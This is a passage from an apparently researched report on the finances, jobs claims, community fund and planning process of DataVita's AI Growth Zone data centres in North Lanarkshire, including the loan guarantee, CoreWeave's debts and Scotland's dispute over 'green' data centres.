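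The £8.2 billion excludes the community fund, which ministers described to the UK Parliament as "a further £540 million". It also excludes the government's £5 million, since the £8.2 billion is meant to be private money.

The figure is no more detailed than it was in January. Stephen Flynn, the Scottish Government's economy secretary, repeated it in August as "more than £8 billion" when the Scottish National Investment Bank announced its loan. A month later, Data Centre Review described the investment and jobs totals as "just estimates".

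### The sums that can be traced

| Sum | What it is for | Status in December 2026 | Overlap with other sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| £45 million | Buying the DV1 building in 2021 | Spent | None, but it predates the plan |
| About £300 million | Loans to expand DV1 and build DV3 | Contracted | CoreWeave's rent should repay it |
| £202 million | Guarantee on part of those loans | Contracted | Adds no money to the £300 million |
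| £1.5 billion | CoreWeave's UK expansion | Announced | May include rent for DV1 and DV3, and some is for other sites |
| £849.6 million | Building DV4 over two years | Proposed | None known |

Work on DV1 and DV3 was well advanced by August, so DataVita has clearly spent some of its own or borrowed money on them, but it does not appear to have published the amount.

The loans, CoreWeave's £1.5 billion and the cost of DV4 add up to £2.65 billion, or 32% of the £8.2 billion. The true share is probably lower, because CoreWeave's £1.5 billion is for the whole UK. When CoreWeave announced the investment, FutureScot reported that its partnership with DataVita was thought to be one of Scotland's largest technology investments, but gave no figure for the Scottish part.

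The £8.2 billion may also include some money twice. CoreWeave described its £1.5 billion as investment in data centre "capacity and operations", which could include rent. Suppose DataVita borrows £100 million to build a hall, then repays the loan with £100 million in rent from CoreWeave over several years. Adding the two sums gives £200 million of investment, but the hall cost only £100 million.

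That leaves at least £5.55 billion with no published source. The loan package, which is less than 4% of the total, is the only contracted part with a known value. CoreWeave's lease is also a contract, probably a valuable one, but the rent has not been disclosed.

If the £8.2 billion includes CoreWeave's investment, up to 18% of it was public knowledge four months before the zone existed, and ministers could not fairly credit the zone with attracting the whole sum.

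### What the whole plan might cost

DV4 is the best guide to the cost of the buildings. At £849.6 million for a reported 120 MW, it costs about £7.1 million per MW, so 500 MW would cost about £3.5 billion at the same rate. The total could be from £3.1 billion to £4.1 billion, depending on whether each MW figure refers to the computers or the whole site.

DV4's price almost certainly excludes the chips. CoreWeave's plans for a data centre in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, give an idea of what those cost. The company intended to commit up to $6 billion to equip the site, which would start at 100 MW and could grow to 300 MW, according to insideHPC's *CoreWeave Reports Record Q3 Results* (2025). It is unclear which size the $6 billion would cover. At about $1.35 to the pound, the rate used in The Star's *Datavita gets US$406mil DC financing* (2026), the equipment would cost £14.8 million per MW if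 the money covered 300 MW, or £44.3 million per MW if it covered only 100 MW. Even at the lower price, chips for 120 MW would cost about £1.8 billion, twice DV4's whole budget.

The next table uses assumed costs of £1.5 million per MW for onshore wind and £0.6 million per MW for solar. These are rough values for British projects, and DataVita has not published its own figures. The table leaves out batteries, private wires, the grid connection and the Innovation Parks, because too little is known about them.

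| Part of the plan | Size | Cost per MW | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre buildings | 500 MW | £7.1 million | £3.5 billion |
| Wind farms | 800 MW | £1.5 million | £1.2 billion |
| Solar farms | 400 MW | £0.6 million | £0.2 billion |
| **Buildings and renewables** | | | **£5.0 billion** |
| Chips and related equipment | 500 MW | £14.8 million to £44.3 million | £7.4 billion to £22.2 billion |
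| **Everything above** | | | **£12 billion to £27 billion** |

A second estimate falls inside this range. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per MW for CoreWeave's Chester site, 500 MW would cost about £14 billion, excluding any wind or solar farms.

The £8.2 billion total is £3.2 billion more than the £5.0 billion the buildings and renewables would cost, but well below the cost of filling the buildings with chips. If £1.5 billion of that £3.2 billion were CoreWeave's, the other £1.7 billion could plausibly pay for the batteries, cables, grid connection and Innovation Parks. The total would then cover the full site, but chips for only the first buildings, and later tenants would have to bring billions of pounds of their own equipment.

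This is only one way to reach the figure. DataVita may have started from a cost per MW, much as DSIT seems to have done for the North East zone. But if the figure includes a lot of chips, the investment would do less for the local economy than the total suggests, because most of the money spent on chips would go to Nvidia and its suppliers abroad.

The £1.4 billion for wind and solar is the least certain part of the plan. nuclear-news' *Revealed* (2026), which reproduces the Guardian's July investigation, reports that HFD Group had posted plans for an energy park in Lanarkshire with up to 19 turbines. The plans did not appear to have entered the planning system. If its turbines were as large as those Boralex is developing at Harthill, the park would have a capacity of about 125 MW and cost around £190 million at the price assumed above. DataVita told the Guardian that its energy commitments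 were "subject to final commercial agreements, planning, grid and consenting processes", so the money for them belongs in the "proposed" category.

### How the August 2026 loan works

The loan package is the best documented part of the finance. The National Wealth Fund calls it a debt facility, an agreed amount that a borrower can usually draw in stages as building work proceeds. It fits together like this:

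1. Three commercial banks, ING, ABN AMRO and Santander, agreed to lend DataVita £252.5 million. ING coordinated the deal, and Santander is the agent, which normally means that it handles payments between DataVita and the lenders.
2. The National Wealth Fund guaranteed 80% of that lending, or £202 million. It promised to cover losses up to that amount but did not lend DataVita anything itself.
3. The Scottish National Investment Bank lent £35 million and Siemens Financial Services lent the rest, both without a guarantee. Siemens' share is unpublished, but it must be about £12.5 million if the package comes to exactly £300 million.
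4. DataVita uses the money to expand DV1 and build DV3. Once the buildings are ready, CoreWeave pays rent under its 15-year lease, and DataVita repays the lenders out of that income.

The interest rate, the repayment period and the Fund's fee for the guarantee do not appear to be public.

The loans probably do not cover the full cost. At DV4's price, £300 million would pay for about 42 MW. The rough estimates based on DV3's floor area suggest that the two projects will add between 48 and 124 MW, although expanding DV1 should be cheaper than constructing a new building. HFD Group has presumably put in its own money, as developers normally have to.

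### What would happen in a default

Suppose DataVita had drawn the whole £300 million and failed before repaying any of it, and the lenders had then sold the buildings and recovered 60% of what they were owed. Assume also that all the lenders have an equal claim on the proceeds, and that the Fund bears 80% of the three banks' remaining losses.

| | Lent | Recovered | Loss before the guarantee | Final loss |
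|---|---|---|---|---|
| ING, ABN AMRO and Santander | £252.5m | £151.5m | £101.0m | £20.2m |
| Scottish National Investment Bank | £35.0m | £21.0m | £14.0m | £14.0m |
| Siemens Financial Services | £12.5m | £7.5m | £5.0m | £5.0m |
| National Wealth Fund | None | None | None | £80.8m |
| **Total** | **£300.0m** | **£180.0m** | **£120.0m** | **£120.0m** |

The two public bodies would together lose £94.8 million, or 79% of the total. The commercial banks would lose 8% of what they lent, while the Scottish National Investment Bank would lose 40%. The Fund might pay the banks the guaranteed amount soon after the default and collect its share of the sale later, but the final losses would be the same.

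The guarantee might not share losses this way. If the Fund had agreed to bear the banks' first £202 million of losses, it would pay the entire £101 million in this example and the banks would lose nothing. The loan announcement does not make clear which arrangement applies. Proportional sharing seems more likely, because the Fund has used the same percentage in another guarantee, which covers up to £400 million of £500 million in NatWest Group lending to social landlords. EuropaWire's *Transforming Social Housing* (2025) explains that this guarantee covers 80% of each loan.

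The amount at risk should fall as DataVita repays. With a 15-year loan at 7% interest and equal yearly payments, DataVita would still owe about £231 million after five years. If it defaulted then, with the same 60% recovery, everyone would lose about a quarter less than in the table.

### Why the lenders wanted a guarantee

CoreWeave had already leased all the new capacity when the banks agreed to lend, which removed the risk of having no tenant, one of the biggest in property development. The rent should also cover the loan repayments. At the rent per MW that Fluidstack is paying Hut 8 in the United States, even 48 MW in Lanarkshire would bring in about £67 million a year, roughly twice the £33 million a year needed to repay £300 million at 7% over 15 years. However, DataVita would also have running costs, and the actual rent may be lower.

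But the lease does not protect the lenders in every situation. A tenant normally starts paying rent only when a building is ready, so a serious delay or overspend could leave DataVita with debts and no income from the project. And if CoreWeave failed, DataVita would have to find another company that wanted a large amount of AI computing space near Airdrie. It might well find one, but CoreWeave would be most likely to fail when other AI companies were struggling too, and a new tenant might then pay less rent.

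The size of the deal is another reason for caution. DataVita is borrowing more than six times what it paid for the DV1 building in 2021, and nearly all the repayments depend on one customer. Oliver Holbourn, the Fund's chief executive, said private finance "can be difficult to secure for emerging infrastructure at this scale". Danny Quinn, DataVita's managing director, said an investment like this in Scottish data centres would have been "unthinkable just two or three years ago".

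If the Fund shares losses proportionally, the guarantee reduces the amount the three banks have at risk from £252.5 million to £50.5 million. The banks still earn interest on the full £252.5 million, less any part of that interest they pay the Fund as a fee.

### CoreWeave's debts

Little matters more to DataVita's lenders than CoreWeave's ability to pay rent until the early 2040s. Fortune (2026) reported CoreWeave's second-quarter results a week before the government announced the loan, and *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) covered the third quarter.

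| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Interest costs | $640 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $626 million | $709 million |
| Contracted future revenue | $104 billion | $132.5 billion |

CoreWeave is growing very quickly, and its customers have signed contracts worth about ten times the revenue it expects for 2026. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that prices for access to the newest Nvidia chips were "setting new highs". Older chips were also renting well. This matters to anyone lending against a 15-year lease because it suggests the equipment keeps its value for longer than some investors feared.

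CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million in the third quarter, which covered only about a quarter of its interest bill. It planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue. To keep building, it needs to keep raising money from lenders, new shareholders and customers who pay in advance.

CoreWeave's debt was about $46.9 billion at the end of September. Fortune (2025) had put it at $14 billion a year earlier, plus $34 billion in payments on leases that had not yet started. Dina quotes an analyst who calls CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

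CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in October, during a wider fall in AI shares, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). They rose by more than 7% in after-hours trading when the third-quarter results came out. CoreWeave owes DataVita the same as before, but the fall makes raising money harder. The company had set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares, each of which would bring in 40% less after a 40% fall.

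Borrowing had become expensive too. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said in November that at current yields the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027. Unsecured debt isn't backed by specific assets, so lenders charge more for the risk. CoreWeave was instead planning a loan tied to its customers' contracts, at a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on its existing junk bonds.

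Investors were willing to lend fairly cheaply against payments from CoreWeave's customers, but wanted around 14% or 15% to rely on CoreWeave alone. Unless DataVita negotiated a large deposit or some other security, its claim to 15 years of rent carries a risk closer to that of lending to CoreWeave alone. CoreWeave does not appear to have disclosed whether a subsidiary signed the lease or whether the parent company guarantees the rent.

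The buildings could stay in use even if CoreWeave failed. If its Lanarkshire computers were earning more than they cost to run, whoever took over the company would have good reason to keep them there and continue paying rent. The buildings are more likely to stand empty if CoreWeave gets into difficulty before installing the chips, because it could then save money by not bringing them to Scotland.

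CoreWeave's £1.5 billion for the UK is about 5% of its planned capital spending for 2026. The company can probably afford it, but could also cut it without much effect on the rest of its business, whereas DataVita's two new projects depend on it.

The loan is signed, so the autumn's market fall matters more for financing DV4, which would cost almost three times as much as the August package and has no announced tenant. If CoreWeave leased DV4 as well, lenders would be even more exposed to a single company and might ask for another guarantee.

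### How much public money is at risk

| Form of support | Amount | Public body | When it costs the public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | £202 million | National Wealth Fund | If DataVita defaults and the three banks lose money |
| Loan | £35 million | Scottish National Investment Bank | If DataVita does not repay in full |
| Grant | Up to £5 million | UK government | When the government pays it |
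| **Total** | **Up to £242 million** | | |

The £242 million is the most that public bodies could lose, excluding interest and legal costs, not the amount they expect to spend. If a default like the one in the example had a 10% chance, the average cost would be about £9.5 million, and the Fund's fees and the Scottish bank's interest would offset some or all of it. The table also excludes the planned electricity discount and relief from business rates, which could be worth much more to DataVita and its tenants over time.

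Private lenders provide about £265 million of the £300 million package but carry about £63 million of the risk. Public bodies carry the other £237 million. UK ministers presented the package as private money, which is true of the cash but not of most of the risk. In the UK Government press release, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, spoke of "using the National Wealth Fund to unlock private finance".

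The Fund said it took on its share to fill the gap in private finance that Holbourn described, support the government's plans for more computing capacity, and lay a foundation for the rest of the growth zone. It had also agreed a strategic partnership in 2025 with the Glasgow City Region, which includes North Lanarkshire. Ross Dobbie of the Scottish National Investment Bank described "a strong commercial proposition with clear long-term strategic value".

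The public bodies may not have been needed if the proposition was so strong. CoreWeave was DataVita's partner by September 2025, and construction was well advanced when the loan was announced, so DataVita started without the guarantee. The Fund has not published evidence that banks refused to lend on their own, or an estimate of how much more they would have charged to do so. But starting work with a parent company's money is much easier than finishing two large projects with it. The private lenders were reluctant to take more than £63 million of risk even with a tenant signed up, which suggests that the Fund was filling a gap.

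Critics have questioned the figures behind the wider programme, though they appear to have written little about the guarantee itself. In March 2026, the Guardian reported that the government had failed to audit multibillion-pound sums in a series of AI announcements, which it called "phantom investments". According to nuclear-news, Cecilia Rikap, an associate professor at University College London, told the Guardian in July that governments were making promises "that ignore the realities of building infrastructure".

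The August loan is less open to that objection than the £8.2 billion, because it has named lenders, a tenant and buildings under construction. Five lenders and the Fund had reason to check DataVita's plans for DV1 and DV3 before committing. Nobody outside the company and the government is known to have checked the plans for the other 96%.

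## Jobs and the community fund

Around 800 of the 3,400 jobs promised for the growth zone are what the UK Government calls "high-paying AI jobs", from researchers and coders to the permanent staff who will run and maintain the data centres. The rest are construction jobs across the whole site, including the renewables park. Glasgow City Region, a partnership of eight councils that includes North Lanarkshire, counts 2,600 construction jobs and lists the 50 apprenticeships separately. DataVita does not appear to have published the trades, employers or start dates for the apprenticeships.

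### Who counts as having a job in the zone

Direct jobs are at the site, indirect jobs are with its suppliers, and induced jobs come from workers spending their wages, for example in local shops. North Lanarkshire Council described the 3,400 jobs as "direct" in *Plans welcomed for North Lanarkshire* (2026) and wrote that there could be up to 7,000 in the wider area, subject to planning permission.

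However, a spokesperson said the UK government's job figures for data centres "include construction, supply chain and wider jobs across the economy". The spokesperson was responding to the countryside charity APRS, which had accused the government of inflating the figures, according to STV News' *Ministers accused of using ‘hugely inflated’ jobs figures for data centres*. This was a defence of the government's figures in general, but if the 3,400 for Lanarkshire already includes supply chain jobs, fewer than 3,400 people would work at the site, and the council's 7,000 may count some of the wider jobs twice.

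The government's method for another zone suggests how this could happen. In reply to a freedom of information request about South Wales, DSIT (2025) explained that it started from a project at Cambois in Northumberland, with 1,200 construction jobs and 400 operational ones. It scaled these figures to the size of the Welsh zone, then multiplied the result by about 1.5 to 1.6. Economists commonly use a multiplier of this size to add indirect and induced jobs.

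DSIT reportedly scaled the Lanarkshire figure from the North East zone, which includes Cambois. Cambois has three construction jobs for each operational one, and Lanarkshire has a similar 3.25 for each AI or data centre job. This similarity is only weak evidence of scaling, because other data centre projects may have a similar balance. If DSIT did use the same multiplier for Lanarkshire, only about 2,100 to 2,300 of the 3,400 jobs would be at the site.

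### Jobs and job-years

A job-year is one person's full-time work for one year. An electrician who works on a building for two years has one job but does two job-years of work.

DataVita expects the construction of DV4 to take two years and provide 2,650 job-years of work, Salivio reports. That is an average of 1,325 workers at a time, though the number would vary during construction. Most would leave when the building was finished, and DV4 would then have 120 permanent posts, which would take about 22 years to provide as many job-years as the construction.

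The 2,600 construction jobs for the whole zone cannot sensibly be job-years, because DV4 alone would provide slightly more than that, but they could be the average number of people at work. If DV4 has a capacity of 120 MW, as one press report suggests, building 500 MW with the same number of job-years per megawatt would take about 11,000 job-years. Spread over four years, that work would employ an average of about 2,750 people, close to the promised number. Spread over eight years, it would employ about 1,375.

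The expansion of DV1 and the construction of DV3 should provide about 600 more construction jobs, according to the Scottish National Investment Bank. Adding these to the 1,325 at DV4 could count some people twice, because DV4 would start after much of the earlier work had finished and some of the same workers could move to it.

DataVita expects at least 40% of DV4's capital contracts to go to local suppliers. If those contracts account for the whole £849.6 million construction budget, 40% would be about £340 million. The published accounts do not define "local", which could mean anything from North Lanarkshire to the whole of Scotland.

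### Whether 800 permanent jobs is realistic

| | Construction work | Permanent posts |
|---|---|---|
| DV1's expansion and DV3 | Around 600 jobs | About 100 |
| DV4 | 2,650 job-years | 120 |
| Whole zone | About 2,600 jobs | Around 800, including AI jobs outside the data centres |

The jobs promised at the three Chapelhall buildings total 220, or 28% of the 800. DV4 would have about one permanent job per MW. At that rate, 500 MW of data centres would have about 500 jobs, and the other 300 would have to come from elsewhere in the zone.

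The best-known British estimate of staffing comes from the trade body techUK. The methods are in techUK's *Annex I*, which appears to belong to its 2024 report, techUK's *Foundations For The Future*. The annex gives two figures for the average number of full-time staff at a data centre:

- 20, from a member of the industry's Data Centre Council, who reckoned on three or four people per shift, two or three shifts a day, and some administrative staff
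- 88, from a study of the data centre company Equinix, which recorded its total number of employees and its number of sites

Stop Climate Chaos Scotland (2026), a coalition that wants a moratorium on very large data centres, cited this range as techUK's estimate for such "hyperscale" sites. But techUK used it for UK data centres in general, with an assumed average capacity of only 5.7 to 7 MW. A site as large as DV4 could reasonably need more than 88 people, so DataVita's figure of 120 is believable.

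But staff numbers do not grow in proportion to power, because a rack that uses ten times as much electricity does not need ten times as many technicians. If techUK's midpoints of 54 staff and 6.35 MW applied at every scale, DV4 would need about 1,020 people and the full 500 MW would need more than 4,200. DataVita promises only 120 at DV4. techUK acknowledges that smaller data centres are likely to have a different economic impact from larger ones.

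IET's *UK data centre boom could create just a quarter of promised jobs* reports that the environmental think tank Verdant used a database of planned data centres to estimate about 10,400 direct jobs across the UK. That is about a quarter of techUK's forecast of more than 40,000 new jobs by 2035, which the government and the industry have often cited.

APRS found that data centres usually employ between 20 and 50 people, so three buildings would employ 60 to 150. CITP, a trade policy research centre, similarly finds in *Mapping the UK's data centres build out* that a billion-euro data centre may employ "only a few dozen technicians". DV4 would cost about a billion euros. On this evidence, DataVita's jobs promise for DV4 is on the high side.

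American data centres also create few permanent jobs for the money invested. CITP cites deals worth about $10 billion that came with an estimated 837 permanent jobs, or about eight per $100 million. In northern Virginia, APRS found only three per $100 million, against 168 in manufacturing. DV4 would have about ten. The comparison is rough, because DV4's price probably leaves out the chips and the American totals may include them.

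The industry argues that payroll figures leave out much of the work a data centre supports. techUK points out that customers send their own engineers to look after their equipment. CoreWeave will need people to install and maintain its chips at Chapelhall, and it is unclear whether the 100 posts at DV1 and DV3 include them. The UK government compares data centres to energy networks and transport, which also matter mainly for what other businesses do with them. But the businesses that use a data centre can be anywhere, so the comparison is a better argument for building data centres in Britain than for expecting jobs in Lanarkshire.

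CITP also cites forthcoming research on 280 French commuting zones between 2011 and 2022. Data centres there increased employment in construction and advanced business services, but the gains were concentrated in large cities and highly skilled work. A former industrial area such as North Lanarkshire might therefore gain less than Glasgow or Edinburgh.

The public cost per job could be high. The American deals in CITP's example received at least $811 million in tax reductions, or about $970,000 for each permanent job. In Lanarkshire, the planned electricity savings of up to £80 million a year would equal up to £100,000 a year for each of 800 jobs, although the government expects lower constraint costs to pay for these savings.

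### The innovation parks and Dell

DataVita needs 580 permanent jobs beyond those at the three Chapelhall buildings to reach 800. Some could come from later data centres and running the wind and solar farms. Most of the researchers and coders would presumably work for companies in the innovation parks.

Peck writes that the parks should attract "hundreds of additional jobs". If "additional" means on top of the 3,400, those jobs cannot also count towards the 800. DataVita has promised an AI Venture Fund for Scottish start-ups, some of which could become tenants, but it does not appear to have published the fund's size.

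DataVita hopes to attract companies that need to be close to large amounts of AI computing. Few companies do, because most customers use AI computing over the internet and would get much the same service at an office in Glasgow or London. Robotics laboratories may be an exception if their machines need very fast responses. Rent, transport and the supply of skilled staff are likely to matter more to most tenants.

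Dell Technologies is the first large company to announce a move to the park. The UK Government said in its August press release that the move would create "high-skilled jobs", but Steve Young, Dell's UK managing director, spoke of "our Scottish team moving to Lanarkshire". Salvador (2026) notes in *Dell joins Lanarkshire AI park* that no figure has been published for new jobs or for Dell's investment.

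If Dell only moves existing staff from elsewhere in Scotland, North Lanarkshire gains office workers that another area loses. The move could still help by bringing customers to local businesses and encouraging other companies to follow. Ministers could also count these jobs among those the zone "supports", since supported jobs do not have to be new.

### The community fund

The fund would provide up to £543 million over 15 years. That maximum averages £36.2 million a year, or about £106 for each of North Lanarkshire's roughly 340,000 residents. The money would pay for skills and training, after-school coding clubs, local charities and foodbanks.

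Ministers presented the fund as part of the government's action on the cost of living, but the money would come from the development rather than the government. It would be raised "as data centre capacity comes online", so a delay to the buildings would also delay the fund. DataVita has promised that an independent board with local representation will decide how to spend the money.

HFD Group's separate £1 million a year does not appear to depend on how many data centres open. If HFD paid it for 15 years, it would come to £15 million, less than 3% of the larger fund.

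DV4's application proposes its own community fund of £75 million over 15 years, also with an independent board. This is presumably part of the £543 million, though DataVita does not appear to have confirmed that. DV4's fund would also pay for the community greenhouse that residents suggested, Scottish Construction Now reports.

DV4 should also produce more than £30 million in business rates for the council over 25 years, or about £1.2 million a year. Scotland pools business rates nationally and shares them among councils, so North Lanarkshire may not gain the full amount. DV4's community fund would be worth £5 million a year to the area while it lasted, about four times the annual business rates.

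### Why DV4 would pay less per megawatt

| | Total over 15 years | Capacity | Per MW each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole zone, as announced | £543 million | 500 MW | £72,400 |
| DV4 | £75 million | 120 MW | £41,700 |
| Whole zone at DV4's rate | £313 million | 500 MW | £41,700 |

If every data centre paid at DV4's rate, the fund would fall £230 million short of the announced maximum. DataVita does not appear to have explained the difference.

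DV4 may be smaller than 120 MW. If it had about 69 MW, the £75 million would match the rate for the whole zone, but DV4 would then be a very expensive building, at more than £12 million per MW.

Another possibility is that the £543 million includes money from the wind farms. Scottish wind developers usually offer communities about £5,000 per MW each year, so 800 MW of wind would add £60 million over 15 years. That would close only about a quarter of the gap.

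The data centres will open gradually, which widens the gap. If capacity rose steadily from zero to 500 MW over the first four years of the fund, it would average 433 MW over the 15 years. The fund would then need about £83,500 a year from each MW in use, twice DV4's rate, to raise £543 million. The simplest explanation may be that "up to £543 million" was an optimistic maximum and DV4's £75 million comes from a more detailed plan.

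Either rate looks affordable if the buildings are full. At the rent that Fluidstack is paying for an American data centre, DV4's contribution would be about 3% of its rent, and the rate for the whole zone would be about 5%. But if DataVita builds only the three Chapelhall data centres, totalling roughly 192 to 268 MW, DV4's rate would raise £120 million to £168 million over 15 years.

### Whether the fund is binding

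No legal agreement to pay the £543 million appears to be public. On the day of the announcement, DSIT told the UK Parliament that £540 million was "committed", but wrote "up to £543 million" in its press release, which sets no minimum. The growth zone's unpublished milestones might require DataVita to set up the fund.

Planning permission may not make the fund binding either. Scottish councils can secure payments through a planning obligation, a legal agreement tied to the land. But planning obligations are meant to address the effects of the development, such as extra traffic, and a general fund for foodbanks and coding clubs would be hard to justify on those grounds. DataVita could instead commit to the fund in a contract with the council or with a charity set up to hold the money.

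The government's new Data Centre Covenant might add some pressure. *Data Centre Covenant* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that developers will have to agree a Local Benefit Plan with "substantial" investment, linked to the size of the project and developed with the local community. It is unclear how this will apply in Scotland or to a zone that already has AI Growth Zone status.

The fund does not appear to be operating yet. In August, the UK Government said in a single sentence that people in Lanarkshire were "already" feeling the benefits and that the fund was "in the works". There is no sign of a board, a way to apply for grants or any payments. This fits the plan to raise money as capacity opens, since neither DV1's expansion nor DV3 appears to be finished. These two projects will be the first test of the fund, but the August loan announcements do not mention any contribution from them.

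### What local people have said

HFD held four consultation events on DV4, on 12 May and 2, 4 and 24 June, according to Public Notice Portal's *Community Consultation Event* (2026). The last was a weekday afternoon session at Mount Pleasant Community Centre, and people could also comment online or by email. DataVita's later design changes suggest that residents' concerns included height and noise, and the greenhouse idea shows that some also looked for ways to benefit from the project.

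Most public information about these events comes from the developer, which has an interest in showing that it listened. News reports of the application do not give the number of people who attended or the share who supported the plan. Scottish law requires a consultation report with every major planning application, so the council should have a fuller record.

The most prominent local critic is Diane Davidson, secretary of the Woodhall, Faskine and Palacecraig Conservation Group, which has campaigned for a decade to protect the green belt. In STV News' *Campaigners reveal concerns over data centre ‘greengrab’ of land*, she said the project "offers so little in return for the community" and that the profits would go to global technology companies. She also said farmers were under "immense pressure" to sell to developers.

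Her group obtained the NatureScot emails about HFD. In The Herald's *South Lanarkshire data centre expansion discussed*, she said that communities had been "kept in the dark" and called the project "green vandalism on an industrial scale". Her group speaks for people who already wanted to protect this land, so its views may not be typical of people in the nearby villages.

Jim Logue, the leader of North Lanarkshire Council and the zone's most prominent local supporter, said it "could be truly transformative". The council sees its existing fibre network and large supply of land for employment as advantages, and says it is working with schools, colleges and universities to train people in digital skills. A spokesperson later said the council supported the zone "in principle" but would judge each planning application on its merits.

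Residents of Newarthill, a village near Newhouse, have more at stake in the possible data centre at South Langridge Farm than in DV4, but HFD has not published figures for a community fund or permanent jobs at that site.

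## Planning consent and the Scottish dispute over data centres

North Lanarkshire Council supports the growth zone in principle, but it must still decide separately whether to permit each building. DSIT's criteria for a zone mainly concern power, land and delivery, while the council assesses each building on its proposed site, including its height, noise, traffic and effect on wildlife. The council makes this assessment against its own development plan and the Scottish Government's National Planning Framework 4 (NPF4). It can treat the zone as a sign of economic benefit and still refuse permission.

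The campaign coalition Stop Climate Chaos Scotland asked the planning minister, Hannah Mary Goodlad, to confirm that councils would keep the power to decide applications inside growth zones, in a letter of 29 September titled *New developments regarding hyperscale data centres* (2026). In June, First Minister John Swinney had said he would consider whether decisions on the largest data centres should be local or national, according to SPICe Spotlight's *Data centres* (2026), a briefing by the Scottish Parliament's researchers.

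### From notice to appeal

A large scheme such as DV4 goes through these steps:

1. **Notice.** The developer tells the council what it has in mind, at least 12 weeks before applying.
2. **Public consultation.** The developer holds at least two public events. Comments at this stage go to the developer. The notice for DV4, in Public Notice Portal's *Chapelhall, North Lanarkshire* (2026), warned residents that their comments were "not official representations to the planning authority", though the developer would record them in a report to the council.
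3. **Application.** The developer seeks either full permission or permission in principle. Once the council has validated the application, the public generally has 21 days to object.
4. **Screening.** The council decides whether the scheme needs an environmental impact assessment (EIA). Developers often ask for this decision before they apply.
5. **Decision.** The council has four months to decide on a major development, unless the developer agrees to wait longer.
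6. **Call-in.** Scottish ministers can take over an application before the council decides. They normally do this only when it raises an issue of national importance.
7. **Appeal.** If the council refuses or runs out of time, the developer can appeal. An official called a reporter usually decides the appeal, but ministers can "recall" it and decide for themselves. Objectors have no equivalent right of appeal and can only challenge the legality of a decision in court.

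City of Edinburgh Council unanimously rejected a data centre at the Gyle, on the west side of the city. In August, Goodlad recalled an appeal over a data centre at Redheughs Avenue, according to the Scottish Government's *Data centre planning direction* (2026). This appears to be the same scheme. A reporter will now make a recommendation and ministers will decide. If North Lanarkshire Council refused DV4, DataVita could appeal and ministers could take over the decision in the same way.

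DV4 would need other consents. SEPA, the environment regulator, says in its guide *Data centres in Scotland* that sites with generators burning fuel at a total rate of 50 MW or more must use the best available techniques to limit pollution. Standby generators able to supply 120 MW of electricity would burn fuel at roughly 300 MW. SEPA adds that generating stations above 50 MW may need ministers' consent under the Electricity Act. It is unclear whether ministers would require this consent for generators that run only in tests and emergencies.

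### The record for each scheme

| Scheme | Stage reached by early December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| DV1's expansion to 40 MW | Approved, with conditions | Reported in December 2025 |
| DV3 | Approved, with conditions | 8 January 2026 |
| DV4 | Application for permission in principle | Around the start of September 2026 |
| South Langridge Farm | Notice of a future application | April 2026 |

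Before the growth zone existed, the council had already approved both buildings that CoreWeave has leased. New Project Media dates the approval letter for DV3 to three weeks before Kendall's announcement. No new data centre in the zone appears to have received permission since.

DV3 was also an easy case because its site is on a cleared industrial estate next to a working data centre. DataVita filed the plans in November 2025 (Oladimeji, 2026, *DataVita Files Plans For Third Data Center At North Lanarkshire Campus, Scotland*), so the council approved them in only about two months. DataVita cannot count on that speed again. DV4 is larger and closer to homes, and South Langridge Farm is farmland. Much of the other land on which DataVita gave notice in January is green belt, where national policy allows only a few kinds of building.

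The developers held four consultation events for DV4, twice the legal minimum. The council does not appear to have announced a decision, and ministers do not appear to have called in the application. Campaigners protested at the site on 20 September, according to *Celebrating a big win and planning what comes next* (Jones, 2026). Kat Jones directs APRS, which has led the campaign against large data centres.

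DataVita is seeking only permission in principle. This appeals to developers because they can find out whether they may build before paying for a finished design. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland complains that many such applications contain too little information to judge, and wants developers to seek full permission. Councils can ask for more information before they decide.

At South Langridge Farm, the 12 weeks after the April notice ended in July. HFD does not appear to have applied yet.

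### What makes a data centre "green"

NPF4 lists the Digital Fibre Network, which includes "green data centres", as a "national development". SPICe Spotlight explains that this status prevents objectors from challenging the principle of the development, though the project still needs planning permission. They can object to DV4's height or its generators, but not on the grounds that Scotland does not need it.

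That rules out the campaigners' main argument, which is about need and total electricity demand. A lot therefore depends on whether DV4 counts as "green", a term the Scottish Government has never firmly defined.

In October 2025, Ivan McKee, then planning minister, said in a written answer that the policy covered AI data centres (reproduced in Action to Protect Rural Scotland, 2025). He left councils to decide which ones were green, and suggested that they consider renewable power, energy efficiency, water use and the reuse of heat. DV4's developers have addressed all four, so the project has a good claim to be green by those criteria.

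Renewable power is the weakest part of the claim. DataVita says DV4 will use 100% renewable energy, which Data Centre Review describes as renewable electricity "backed by certified Scottish generation". DataVita could meet that description with certificates alone, without adding any wind or solar power. In Tom Quinn's article *Data Centres “Shredding” Scotland’s Net Zero Goals, Say Campaigners*, Jones made a similar point about the industry in general. If using Scottish grid electricity makes a data centre green, she said, then "every household and business in Scotland is green".

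Swinney gave MSPs a different answer in June 2026, defining a green data centre as one "approved with due account taken of the environmental implications". This is circular, because a council has to know whether a scheme is green before it can decide how much the policy favours it. The government also departed from the definition in August, when it called the Edinburgh scheme under appeal a "proposed green data centre", although nobody had approved it.

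APRS also complains that the emissions assessment for this part of NPF4 did not deal with "hyperscale" data centres, the very large sites that AI companies want. In the September letter, which the charity co-signed, the coalition asks ministers to align the definition with that assessment and limit it to small data centres that support fibre broadband. The Scottish Greens add in *Stop hyper-scale data centres in Scotland* (2026) that officials prepared the framework in 2022, before ChatGPT's public launch. McKee's answer shows that ministers read the policy much more broadly. But the dates support the campaigners, because it is hard to see how anyone could have assessed a rush of 500 MW proposals that had not yet begun.

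One major developer lobbied the government to publicly endorse its own definition of a "green" data centre, according to documents obtained by the investigative outlet The Ferret and reported in *What makes a data centre 'green'?* (Dobson, 2026).

### The argument over environmental assessments

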